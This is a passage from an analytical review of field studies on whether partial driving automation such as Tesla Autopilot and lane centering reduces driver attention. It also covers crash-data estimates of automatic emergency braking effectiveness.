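| Can safeguards hold attention? | Not for long | Yes, but most drivers hardly need them | Yes, if they keep the person involved |

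If attention holds up but crashes do not fall, drivers may be watching the road without gaining anything from the automation.

The question about backups concerns whether the person or the machine does the supervising. A good record for machines that catch a person's errors would not refute the general argument, but it would support Billings's principle that automation should monitor the operator, and it would give designers a reason to choose that arrangement when they can.

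If attention does fall, the case for partial automation depends on whether safeguards can restore it. The usual safeguard in cars is driver monitoring, which detects inattention and prompts the driver. Parasuraman and colleagues instead restored people's monitoring by having them do the task themselves, so their result does not show that a prompt to look at the road would be enough.

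## Studies in which drivers stayed attentive

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Virginia Tech and the University of Utah have found little or no fall in attention among people driving partially automated cars on public roads. How much this counts against the general argument that automation reduces attention depends on how used the drivers were to the automation and how often it needed correcting.

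### Tesla owners at MIT

Fridman and colleagues fitted cameras and data recorders to 29 cars, 23 of them Teslas, and filmed the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead. Participating owners drove their own cars as usual for more than a year. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the team used 323,384 miles of driving to study Autopilot, Tesla's combination of ACC and lane centering. Drivers had it on for 34.8 percent of the distance, or about 112,500 miles.

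The team studied whether drivers maintained "functional vigilance", the ability to notice and respond in time to situations that the automation may not handle. They examined 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot went off and the driver was in full control again. Annotators labeled a disengagement a "tricky situation" if the road presented a challenge. Several people then judged whether the driver had acted in time, continuing until they agreed. The abstract gives the number of tricky situations as 8,729, while Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, gives 8,682. The annotators found no late or missed responses.

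According to Rei, drivers acted before the problem had developed in 90.6 percent of the situations and reacted promptly once it had in another 4.5 percent, with the remaining 4.9 percent classed as "other". The team thinks drivers learned the system's limits by using it and ran into trouble often enough not to trust it too much. The figures are consistent with this, as they average one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. A participant who commented on Rei's post had learned that Autopilot handled the crests of hills badly, and also watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

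If so, Endsley's automation conundrum applies, and the result may hold only for cars of that period. Rei notes that fewer than a quarter of the cars had even the second generation of Autopilot hardware and most of the miles were driven on older software.

The main weakness of the study is that it sampled only disengagements. A driver who notices a problem and takes over produces a disengagement. Suppose instead that the driver is reading a message when the car starts to wander at a worn lane marking, and that the car finds the lane again by itself. Autopilot stays on, so the annotators never see the lapse. The method can catch a driver who takes over late, but it can miss one who should have taken over and never did. It would have been better to pick out hazards from the video of the road, whether or not the driver did anything, and then check how the driver responded to each. (A later study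 of the same MIT data did find less attention with Autopilot on, Electrek reports.)

The study also does not compare Autopilot with manual driving, because a driver who is already steering cannot take over. It can therefore support the claim that Autopilot drivers stay ready to take over, but not that they are as attentive as they would be when driving manually.

### How much a perfect score proves

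Even if the annotators had seen every lapse, 112,500 miles is a small sample. If drivers' failures to respond happen at random, once every *N* miles on average, the chance of seeing none in 112,500 miles is e^(−112,500/*N*). This falls to 5 percent when 112,500/*N* is about 3, which makes *N* about 37,500. Observing no failures is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a rate as high as one failure every 37,500 miles.

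American police record very roughly one crash per 500,000 miles of driving. Most failures to respond would not end in a crash, because the car often handles the situation or another driver gives way. But if one in ten did, a failure every 37,500 miles would mean a crash every 375,000 miles, which is more frequent than the average. The study is too small to rule this out.

The small number of drivers also limits the evidence, because lapses probably cluster in a few people. If one Tesla owner in eight were prone to lapses, a random group of 23 owners would include none of them about one time in twenty.

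The figure of 8,700 situations overstates how often the study tested drivers' reactions to a surprise. In nine cases out of ten the driver saw the problem coming, which is good driving and shows that people knew where Autopilot was weak. But the general argument is mostly about failures that nobody sees coming, and only the prompt reactions, 4.5 percent of the total or about 390 cases, resemble those. Finding no failures in 390 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 130.

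Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, objects mainly to how MIT chose its drivers. It recruited them through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Niedermeyer thinks that many were Tesla fans, and some probably shareholders, who had a reason to drive well in front of the cameras. The participant on Slashdot, who had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre, reported remembering the cameras and paying extra attention perhaps 1 percent of the time. That is only one person's impression, but people could plausibly forget a camera after a year. Enthusiasts may also know more about their cars than later buyers do, and that possibility is harder to dismiss. The MIT team acknowledged that its drivers were unusually tech-savvy and included no high-risk groups such as teenagers.

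Niedermeyer also objects that MIT checked participants' driving records and gave them more training than a buyer gets. This seems less serious because those conditions applied to people who borrowed MIT's cars for a month, while the Tesla drivers used their own. The training that Fridman and colleagues describe covered the systems in Volvos and Cadillacs.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cited the study as evidence of drivers' vigilance. Yet Niedermeyer quotes Musk as saying earlier that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. Experienced users may also drive most of the miles, so the remark does not show that they crash at a higher rate, but it does suggest that the failures missing from MIT's sample happen elsewhere. MIT's own web page on the study, quoted in the forum thread *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*,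 is more cautious than the abstract and says that drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance".

### Random moments on the road at Virginia Tech

Russell and colleagues avoided the problem with disengagements by choosing moments at random. For each of their 120 drivers, they sampled up to twelve 15-second clips in each of three conditions: both ACC and the steering system on, only one on, and neither on although both were available. A random clip can show inattention that had no consequences. In the table, the events and miles with neither system on include only driving above 40 mph.

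| | Both on | One on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1,295 | 1,083 | 1,052 |
| Clips with a secondary task | 59.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Time with eyes off the road during a secondary task | 13.2% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Safety-critical events | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Miles driven | 70,384 | 50,454 | 42,431 |

Secondary tasks were slightly less common with both systems on. After Russell and colleagues adjusted for traffic, weather, type of road and the driver's age and sex, the p-value was 0.0506, just above the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that automation made no difference, although the data showed a slight decrease. The whole decrease was in mental tasks that need neither eyes nor hands, which drivers did in 39.0 percent of clips with neither system on and 31.7 percent with both on. The result is less encouraging for that reason, since tasks that take the eyes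 off the road did not show a similar decline.

The difference in time with eyes off the road was in the opposite direction, at 13.2 versus 11.7 percent. That is about a fifth of a second in a 15-second clip, and chance could easily account for it (p = 0.11). Drivers looked away partly because of the automation itself. With both systems on, they were adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel in 17.7 percent of clips, and some of this is necessary to supervise the systems.

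The clips can show a general change in habits but not rare lapses. The 1,295 clips with both systems on total 5.4 hours, out of roughly a thousand hours of such driving. If every driver had ignored the road for ten seconds once an hour, only about nine clips would have captured any part of a lapse, too few to change the averages noticeably.

Russell and colleagues also checked whether drivers used the systems as the manufacturers intended. Drivers had both hands completely off the wheel in only 45 of the 1,295 clips, and nobody had attached an object to the wheel to imitate the driver's hands. But drivers had both systems on in the rain in 81 clips, and on roads that were neither interstates nor divided highways in 140. Some improper use appeared in 19 percent of the clips, and this share did not change over the four weeks. Drivers were less likely to switch the systems on in rain or heavy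 traffic, so they did take conditions into account, though they did not always follow the manual.

### Alerts that got no reaction

Drivers first reacted to a hands-off alert after 0.94 seconds on average, but this excludes the 23 of 118 alerts that got no visible reaction within five seconds, when the researchers stopped measuring. Counting each of those as five seconds, the minimum possible, raises the average to 1.7 seconds. In 35 cases, no hand returned to the wheel within five seconds. Counting those the same way raises the average time to a hand on the wheel from 1.79 to 2.7 seconds.

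Russell and colleagues attribute the slow and missing responses to drivers who were deliberately testing how long the car would steer itself, often while explaining it to a passenger. They describe four of the 23 cases without a reaction. All four happened in daytime and clear weather, with the driver looking ahead, and in three the driver's hands were hovering near the wheel. Deliberate testing is a reasonable explanation for these four, but the other 19 could include drivers who did not notice.

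### What the near-crashes can show

Above 40 mph, safety-critical events were about as frequent with both systems on as with neither on. The first rate was 1.12 times the second, but with only 20 events, the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.45 to 2.8. Automation could have more than halved the rate or nearly tripled it, and a study of this size would often have found no link either way.

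### How new the drivers were, and how good the cars

Only 29 percent of the Virginia Tech drivers had ever driven a car with an automatic steering feature, and four weeks is a short time to become complacent. Over that time, drivers came to trust ACC more and their trust in the steering changed little, but they did not take up more secondary tasks with the systems on. This is mild evidence against the claim that attention falls as trust grows.

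Time spent on a single trip mattered more. Drivers were doing a secondary task in 78 percent of the clips from trips lasting over two hours, compared with 61 percent on shorter ones. Conversation with a passenger accounted for the largest part of the increase, becoming more than twice as common. A separate study of single four-hour trips had similar results.

The cars are a bigger limitation. They were Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo models from 2015 to 2017, and all of them needed frequent intervention. Some of the steering systems acted only as the car approached a lane marking, which is closer to lane departure prevention than to lane centring. Russell and colleagues pooled the results for all five models, so we can't tell whether drivers behaved differently in the most capable car than in the least capable. The study is good evidence about cars that need frequent correction,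 but it provides little evidence about systems that rarely need it.

### Heart rate, reaction time and brain activity in Utah

Lohani and colleagues, the Utah group, directly measured the state of 71 drivers, aged 21 to 64, in a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo. In each car, a driver did four sessions of about 20 minutes on two motorways, covering the same roads by hand and with automation. This is the most tightly controlled comparison in these studies because drivers could not reserve the automation for easy stretches.

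Heart rate, averaged over the cars and age groups, differed by only a few hundredths of a beat per minute between manual and automated driving. Reaction times to the vibrating motor on the arm averaged 479 milliseconds in manual driving and 493 with automation. Drivers reacted more slowly with automation in seven of the eight combinations of car and age group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A car at 70 mph travels less than a foot and a half in 14 milliseconds, so even if the slowing is real, it hardly matters for safety.

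A nonsignificant result may mean only that a study was too small, so Lohani and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The factors were 0.0002 for heart rate and reaction time and 0.0004 for heart rate variability, so the data were 2,500 to 5,000 times more probable under a model that left out automation than under one that included it. By the usual classification, this is "extreme" evidence of no difference.

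These numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. The fuller model included an overall effect of automation and allowed that effect to vary with every combination of age and car. Bayes factors penalise a model for each addition that does not improve its predictions, so much of the result is evidence that the effect did not vary in these ways. For reaction time, a standard approximation based on the published test of automation alone gives odds of only between about 2 to 1 and 6 to 1 in favour of no difference. The study makes a large difference very unlikely, but automation may quite possibly have slowed reactions slightly.

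The team also recorded the brain activity of 71 drivers from both age groups in the same four cars. Frontal theta waves, an index of mental workload, and parietal alpha waves, an index of the driver's visual engagement, did not differ between manual and partially automated driving. *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018), an earlier experiment by the same group, tested drivers only in a Tesla Model S. Lohani and colleagues list it among the studies that instead found lower mental demand with automation.

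Conditions in the 2021 experiment favoured attentiveness. Each session was shorter than the half hour after which Bainbridge expected monitoring to fail, and drivers took a break between sessions. A research assistant sat in the passenger seat. The reaction test may also have kept drivers awake by giving them something to do. All the drivers were beginners, and most said they would not feel comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely. Lohani and colleagues warn that experienced drivers may respond differently, and cite a study in which automation reduced perceived workload for experienced users but not for beginners.

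### A weekly day without automation

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed people for longer and without an experimenter in the car. They lent partially automated cars to 30 commuters new to the technology for six to eight weeks and encouraged them to use the automation on the motorway whenever they felt comfortable. The commuters used it more than 70 percent of the time, far more than the Virginia Tech drivers.

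Once a week, on a day the researchers picked at random, the driver had to leave the automation off. This addresses a problem in most studies of ordinary driving. If a driver always turns automation off in heavy traffic and never texts there, texting will be more common with automation on, even if automation has no effect on it. On the control day, the same driver also drives the quiet stretches by hand, so the researchers can see how much the driver texts there. Choosing the day at random prevents drivers from saving it for an easy or difficult commute.

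For each control day, Cooper and colleagues analysed another day from the same week with similar weather, when the driver was free to choose whether to use automation. This gave them video of drivers using automation, choosing to drive by hand, and driving by hand on instruction. They coded 297 hours of video, including 124 hours with automation on. The coders covered the part of their screens that showed whether automation was on with painter's tape, so their expectations could not influence what they recorded.

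The published results are test statistics, which do not directly show how large the differences were. The table converts them into approximate differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Positive numbers mean the behaviour was more common with automation on.

| Behaviour | Compared with driving by hand out of choice | Compared with the control day |
|---|---|---|
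| Visible signs of fatigue | +0.19 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| All secondary tasks | +0.37 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Listening to the radio | +0.29 | +0.18 |
| Text messaging | +0.17 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Fidgeting | +0.18 | −0.15 (not significant) |

Compared with the control day, the only significant increase was in listening to the radio, which poses little risk. An ordinary naturalistic study would have had only the first column of results, and would have reported that automation makes drivers more tired and more distracted. Cooper and colleagues also found that drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. The two comparisons probably differ because people turn automation off when driving gets harder, and are also more alert and less inclined to text at those times.

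Some of this bias remains even with the control day, because that day includes difficult stretches on which the driver would have turned the automation off, while the driving with automation is mostly on easier ones. The fairest comparison would be between the whole control day and the whole free day, which differ only in the instruction. People are more likely to text or become drowsy on easy roads, so the remaining bias makes automation look worse, and the small differences in the second column are, if anything, exaggerated.

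The estimates are also imprecise. Each has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way, so the true change in texting could be anywhere from a slight decrease to an increase of about 0.2. The study makes a large increase in distraction unlikely, at least for new users on a familiar commute, but it can't exclude a small one. It recorded what drivers were doing but not how they handled hazards.

### Changes over the weeks

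Drivers handled phones and other devices more often as the weeks passed, but the increase was no steeper with automation on. They seem to have relaxed as they got used to a borrowed car with cameras in it. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which may explain the whole increase in texting.

System warnings are a more worrying sign. The cars gave these when drivers put too little pressure on the wheel or, in the Cadillac, looked away from the road. Among drivers who got any, warnings became more frequent over the study (p = 0.002), and the rate varied from one every half hour or so to nearly two a minute. Some drivers treated them as a nuisance to silence with a light touch on the wheel. Only one of the 30 drivers had the Cadillac, so nearly all the warnings were about pressure on the wheel rather than where drivers looked. Drivers may have been learning how loosely they could hold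 the wheel while still watching the road. Cooper and colleagues suggest that drivers were testing the system's limits and also that they were monitoring it in a more relaxed way, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. In another study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, signs of disengagement became more than twice as likely after a month.

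The same 30 drivers also took five-hour road tests, with and without automation, before and after their weeks with the cars. Amy McDonnell and other members of the Utah team repeated the brain recordings in these tests. After six weeks of practice, they still found no difference in brain activity between manual and partially automated driving. Drivers did respond more slowly to the vibrating motor with automation on, which makes it more likely that the small slowing in the earlier experiment was real. The slower responses may mean that supervising the automation takes more mental effort than driving by hand, at least for people with a few weeks' experience.

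## Studies in which attention fell, and why results differ

*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison of driving with and without partial automation, found that drivers took up secondary tasks more often when the systems were on than when they were available but off. They also spent a larger share of their time on those tasks. The study used four naturalistic datasets: two of drivers experienced with Level 2 systems, one of drivers new to them, and one of drivers in cars without automation. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer than experienced ones to do tasks on the centre console and instrument panel.

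Comparing driving with the automation on to driving with it available but off excludes roads where the automation couldn't have worked, but still includes heavy traffic and roadworks, where drivers often choose to steer for themselves. Most of the studies that found less attention have this problem.

### Owners and borrowers

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) analysed two Virginia Tech datasets side by side, one from Russell and colleagues' four-week loans and the other from a year of driving by people who owned their cars.

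With ACC and automatic steering on, the owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing a secondary task that occupied their eyes or hands. If drivers did such tasks in 30 percent of clips with automation off, 1.8 times the odds would mean about 44 percent with it on. The owners also looked at things unrelated to driving more often and for longer. The borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to do a secondary task when driving by hand.

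Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers pass through three phases. They first test the system and distrust it, then adapt to it and may start to rely on it too much, and finally, as experienced users, may become inattentive or drowsy. The distraction results fit this pattern, but the drowsiness results do not. Borrowers showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4 percent of clips with both systems on, while owners showed them in only four sampled trips, or 0.6 percent.

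The two datasets also differ in method. For the owners, the team matched each clip with automation on to a clip from the same driver with automation off, at a similar speed and time of day. They did not match the borrowers' clips. This difference may explain part of the contrast between owners and borrowers.

### Hours of use

Klauer, Han and colleagues, in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, studied the borrowers again, this time with matched clips, and sorted them by how long each driver had used the automation: under three hours, three to eight, or over eight. They kept the 82 drivers who had used it for more than three hours. They also separated high-risk tasks such as texting, which earlier research had linked to crashes, from low-risk ones such as adjusting the radio.

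*Exploring Driver Adaptation to L2 System Features*, by Klauer and Fincannon, reports that high-risk tasks became more common from phase to phase when the automation was on, and less common when it was off (p = 0.005 for the difference between the trends). Averaged over the phases, on and off did not differ significantly, so an average can hide a change within the four weeks. This makes it less reassuring that Russell and colleagues found no growth in secondary tasks in the same cars, since they did not separate the dangerous tasks or count hours of use.

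The decline with automation off is harder to explain by complacency, which should not affect manual driving. Drivers may have learned to save their texting for when automation was on, so they might not have texted more overall. They may also have become more selective about where they used automation, driving only the harder stretches by hand. And the last phase includes only the heaviest users, who may have differed from the rest from the start.

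*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar change in 29 people who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist combines ACC with lane centering. The team published results for the first group of ten in 2021, then added two more groups. The table gives the share of motorway time drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

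| Group | Weeks | By hand | With Pilot Assist | Hours analysed with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The apparent growth in complacency in groups A and B rests on very little driving. Group B's 24.7 percent comes from about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming or handling objects, so one or two drivers eating a meal could have produced it. In group A, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks could have been due to chance, although handling a phone and driving with both hands off the wheel increased significantly.

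Group C provides much more data, and its drivers were about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist from the beginning. They averaged two hours with it in the first fortnight, against about ten minutes in group A, so they may have got through the cautious stage within days. Training may also explain their early distraction. The researchers had stressed the system's limits when training groups A and B, while group C heard more about its benefits. Volvo had also updated the software so that the steering cut out less often, which would fit the argument that people watch a more reliable system less. But group B had the same steering update and behaved differently.

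### Longer glances

Several studies measured where drivers looked, and their results agree better than those of the studies of secondary tasks. Morando and colleagues, in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), analysed 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The most frequent and longest were down or towards the centre console for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 percent of those lasted over two seconds. Drivers also made fewer of the off-road glances that driving requires, such as mirror checks. Their glances at the road hardly changed in length.

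*Visual attention and steering wheel control* studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after Autopilot came on, the owners glanced down and at the centre console more often and drove hands-free more often. Boredom takes time to develop, so it can't be the cause. Either the owners had already learned to relax as soon as the system took over, or they switched it on because they wanted to do something else.

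In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) gave ten commuters a Tesla for one week and told them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. With Autopilot on, drivers took longer single glances away from the road, and the longest total time they looked away during a cluster of glances also increased. Gaspar and Carney emphasise these long "outlier" glances, which can greatly affect safety while barely changing the average.

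The largest dataset comes from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars that employees drove. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 10,139 sequences in which a driver used the touchscreen, 714 of them with both ACC and lane centering on. Glances at the screen were on average 12 percent longer with ACC alone than in manual driving, and 20 percent longer with both systems on. The odds of at least one glance over two seconds were 3.6 times as high with both on as in manual driving. In the paper's statistical model, this raises the probability of such a glance for a typical trip from about 28 percent to 59 percent.

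Ebel and colleagues also conclude that automation makes drivers more likely to start touchscreen tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The data include only sequences in which the driver was already using the screen. Within these, drivers with automation on were more likely to be using a map or a list, but the study can't show that they reached for the screen more often. The team also discarded any sequence in which the automation changed state, for example because the driver braked. This excludes some moments when a driver with automation on noticed trouble and responded, which may exaggerate the difference in glances.

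### Near-crashes among owners

Kim, Song and Doerzaph (2020), in *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences*, examined 235 safety-critical events from the same year of owners' driving data that Dunn and colleagues used. At least one automated feature was on in 47 of them, and in 27 of those (57 percent) the driver was misusing it by the standards of the owner's manual.

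That figure sounds worse than it is, because 24 of the 27 cases involved a secondary task, and any task in the five seconds before the event counted, whether or not it contributed. By the same test, drivers were doing a secondary task in 51 percent of events with automation on and 44 percent of events in manual driving. With only 47 events, chance could easily produce a gap of seven points. To show that misuse causes near-crashes, the team would also need to know how often drivers misused the automation when nothing went wrong.

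The events do not suggest that automation is especially dangerous either. Automation was on during 20 percent of them and, in an earlier sample of the same driving, for 24 percent of the time. The lower share does not show a benefit, because drivers use automation mostly on motorways, where events should be rarer anyway. All seven crashes happened in manual driving, but there would be about a 15 percent chance of that even if automation made no difference.

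In 20 of the 47 events, drivers switched ACC off because another vehicle was cutting in ahead, and all of them avoided a crash. Twelve of them had been doing a secondary task in the preceding seconds. A secondary task therefore does not always prevent a timely response, though a sample of near-crashes naturally includes many drivers who responded in time.

### Which differences explain the conflict

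The table sets the main studies beside each other. "Chosen" means that drivers decided when to have the automation on.

| Study | Drivers | Car | Use | Result with automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | Owners, over a year | Own | Chosen | Took over in time |
| Russell and colleagues | Mostly new, four weeks | Lent | Chosen | No clear change |
| Lohani and colleagues | New, short sessions | Lent | Instructed | No clear change |
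| Cooper and colleagues | New, six to eight weeks | Lent | Chosen, with a weekly day off | Little change from the day off |
| Dunn and colleagues | Owners, a year | Own | Chosen | More secondary tasks |
| *Visual attention and steering wheel control* | Owners | Own | Chosen | More glances down |
| Gaspar and Carney | One week | Lent | Encouraged | Longer glances |
| Reagan and colleagues | Mostly new to ACC, four weeks | Lent | Chosen | More secondary tasks, in two groups only later |
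| Ebel and colleagues | Expert employees | Employer's | Chosen | Longer glances |

**Ownership** does not separate the studies in which attention fell from those in which it didn't, since both groups include lent cars and owned cars. People might behave better in a car that belongs to a research institute, but no study has followed the same people in both kinds of car. Owners also have more experience and have chosen to buy the system, so Dunn and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership.

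**Experience** has direct support from Klauer, Han and colleagues, who compared the same drivers at different stages. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gaspar and Carney found longer glances within a week, and *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, by Antin, Klauer and colleagues, found them in the first three hours of use. Conversely, the commuters in Cooper and colleagues' study texted little more with automation on than on the day without it, though most must have used automation for more than eight hours in total. They each spent about four hours with it on in the coded video alone, which covered only one free day a week.

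**Drivers' choice of when to use automation** is another explanation with direct support, and it probably accounts for a good part of the conflict. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers did more secondary tasks with automation than when they chose to drive by hand. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, and it mostly disappeared when automated driving was compared with the control day instead. Dunn and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.8 converts to roughly 0.32 standard deviations. The two studies counted different tasks, so the match is only suggestive, but a difference of that size can arise largely from drivers' choices. Matching clips by speed and time of day would not remove the effect of those choices.

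*Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022), a Dutch study with a different design, found something similar. People drove without automation for a month and then used it as they liked for two. Ten drivers had usable data. On motorways, the amount they turned their heads did not differ between driving with automation and the first month. They turned their heads more when they later chose to drive by hand than they had in the first month. People seem to take the wheel when they need to look around. The measure is crude, however, because the team couldn't reliably tell from head position where a driver was looking.

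Instructions to use automation remove some of this choice. Lohani and colleagues told drivers when to use automation throughout their experiment and found no clear change in attention, but the drivers were also beginners with a researcher beside them, which could also explain the result. Gaspar and Carney encouraged their drivers to use Autopilot, and the drivers still looked away for longer, so the effect does not require free choice.

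**A longer coded window** raises the number of tasks a study counts whether automation is on or off, so window length is unlikely to turn a decrease into an increase. Short random clips may also miss the outlier glances that Gaspar and Carney found. Nobody appears to have recoded the same drives with different windows to see whether the comparison between automation and manual driving changes.

**The choice of measure** matters more. Antin and colleagues studied 82 of the drivers from Russell and colleagues' study, plus 14 people in their seventies. They did not count looks at the instrument panel as looks away, and they left out clips in which the driver never looked away. On this measure, the mean and longest glances were significantly longer with automation on, but the number of glances was the same and the total time did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). Largely the same drivers can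 therefore appear attentive or inattentive, depending on which glances researchers count and whether they average them.

Drivers' glances also don't always match their responses. The MIT drivers took over in time in every difficult situation the annotators saw, while Morando and colleagues found long downward glances around Autopilot disengagements. Both findings can be true because most long glances end before anything happens. In Lee and colleagues' simulator study, by contrast, drivers looked in time but responded late.

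Drivers, including some new ones, probably look away from the road for longer when using partial automation, and as drivers gain experience, they probably shift risky tasks towards periods of automated driving. It is much less certain how much of the increase in secondary tasks is due to automation.

### Looking away when it is safe

Defenders of current systems can accept all of this and reply that drivers look away when the road allows it. The quick change after Autopilot comes on and the decline in high-risk tasks with automation off are both consistent with that. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 49 percent of drivers said they were more comfortable doing secondary tasks with ACC on. If they text no more than before, but do it on quiet stretches instead of busy ones while the car holds its lane and distance, the trip may be safer.

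Ebel and colleagues' data allow a partial test of whether drivers look away only when it is safe, since such drivers should do so less in fast bends. Drivers steering by hand fit this pattern. Above 100 km/h, the study's model puts their probability of a long glance during touchscreen use at about 25 percent on straight roads and 9 percent in bends. With ACC and lane centering on, the probability is higher in bends, at about 65 percent compared with 52 percent on straight roads. Bends are among the places where lane centering is most likely to fail, so a driver supervising it has more reason to look up there, even if the bend is no longer demanding to steer through. The figures are uncertain because some combinations of speed, bend and automation had only 30 to 50 sequences.

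Drivers can also choose a good moment to look away and still look away for too long. Reagan and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to start a task when they see no threat, but that the longer they look away, the more likely a threat is to appear unseen. Suppose a hazard leaves three seconds to act, and a driver who is looking at the road needs one and a half. A two-second glance away is then dangerous only if the hazard appears in the first half second, while a four-second glance is dangerous if it appears in the first two and a half seconds. In this example, doubling the length of the glance makes it five times as risky. ACC's longer following gap may offset some of this risk, but not for a hazard it cannot detect.

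Nobody yet knows how dangerous a given task is with automation on. Klauer and Fincannon point out that their "high-risk" label comes from cars without automation and that they did not analyse risk. Testing the reply would take four kinds of data:

- **When tasks begin.** If drivers switch automation on in order to text, tasks should cluster just after it comes on. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with Virginia Tech that will look for this in over 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months.
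- **Total distraction per trip.** Researchers could compare whole days with and without automation, using random control days like those of Cooper and colleagues. If drivers only move their tasks around, the totals should be the same.
- **Hazards on the road.** With hazards marked from the road video alone, as the MIT study needed, researchers could check whether long glances avoid them as well with automation on as with it off.
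- **The risk of each task.** Suppose drivers are texting in 5 percent of ordinary driving with automation on. If they are also texting in about 5 percent of the crashes and near-crashes, the texting adds little risk. If the figure is 15 percent, drivers are not choosing their moments well enough.

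## Crash data for emergency braking and lane departure systems

AEB and lane departure prevention are the baseline for judging what ACC and lane centering add. The baseline systems back up the driver, whereas Bainbridge and Norman warned about automation that a person has to back up. Enough cars now have these systems for researchers to use police and insurance records to measure how well they work.

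### Quasi-induced exposure

Police reports record crashes but not how far each car travels. If cars with AEB have fewer rear-end crashes, their owners may simply drive less. Most of the studies below get round this with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses a second type of crash as a stand-in for mileage:

1. Pick a crash that the system could prevent. For AEB, this is running into the back of another vehicle (a "striking" crash).
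2. Pick a control crash that the system should not affect. The usual choice is getting hit from behind (a "struck" crash), which happens more often the more a person drives in traffic, with or without AEB.
3. Divide striking crashes by struck crashes, separately for cars with and without the system.
4. Divide the ratio for equipped cars by the ratio for unequipped cars, and subtract the result from 1.

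As a formula:

effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, equipped cars) / (striking ÷ struck, unequipped cars)

Suppose the records contain 100 striking and 200 struck crashes for equipped cars, and 200 of each for unequipped cars. The ratios of striking to struck crashes are 0.5 and 1, so AEB has cut striking crashes by 50 percent. If the owners of the equipped cars had driven twice as far, the counts would have been 200 and 400, and the ratio would still be 0.5.

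The method gives a biased estimate if the system changes the number of control crashes. AEB can brake sharply, and the driver behind may not stop in time. If this caused equipped cars to be struck in 220 crashes instead of 200, the estimate would rise from 50 to 55 percent, so a harmful side effect would make AEB look better. One way to check for this bias is to use real mileage. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) did this for two classes of vehicle, with readings from the cars and from dealers. Later PARTS reports cite the results to support using the usual control crash.

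### Braking and rear-end crashes

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and the US road safety agency, NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the partnership and analyses the data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used vehicle identification numbers to match the factory records of 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with police reports from 16 states. This identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

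The published counts show how the formula works on real data:

| | Striking | Struck | Striking ÷ struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

These ratios imply a reduction of 58 percent, but PARTS estimates 49 percent. Cars with AEB are newer on average, and newer cars also crash less for other reasons. PARTS therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the car's type and model year, the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, speed limit and several other factors.

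PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeated the analysis by severity, as judged by police at the scene. AEB cut all striking crashes by 49.1 percent, those with a moderate or worse injury by 55.3 percent, and those with a fatal or serious injury by 41.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 36.2 to 46.9). The benefit is therefore clearly smaller for the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that more of these involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. There were too few fatal crashes for a stable estimate of deaths alone.

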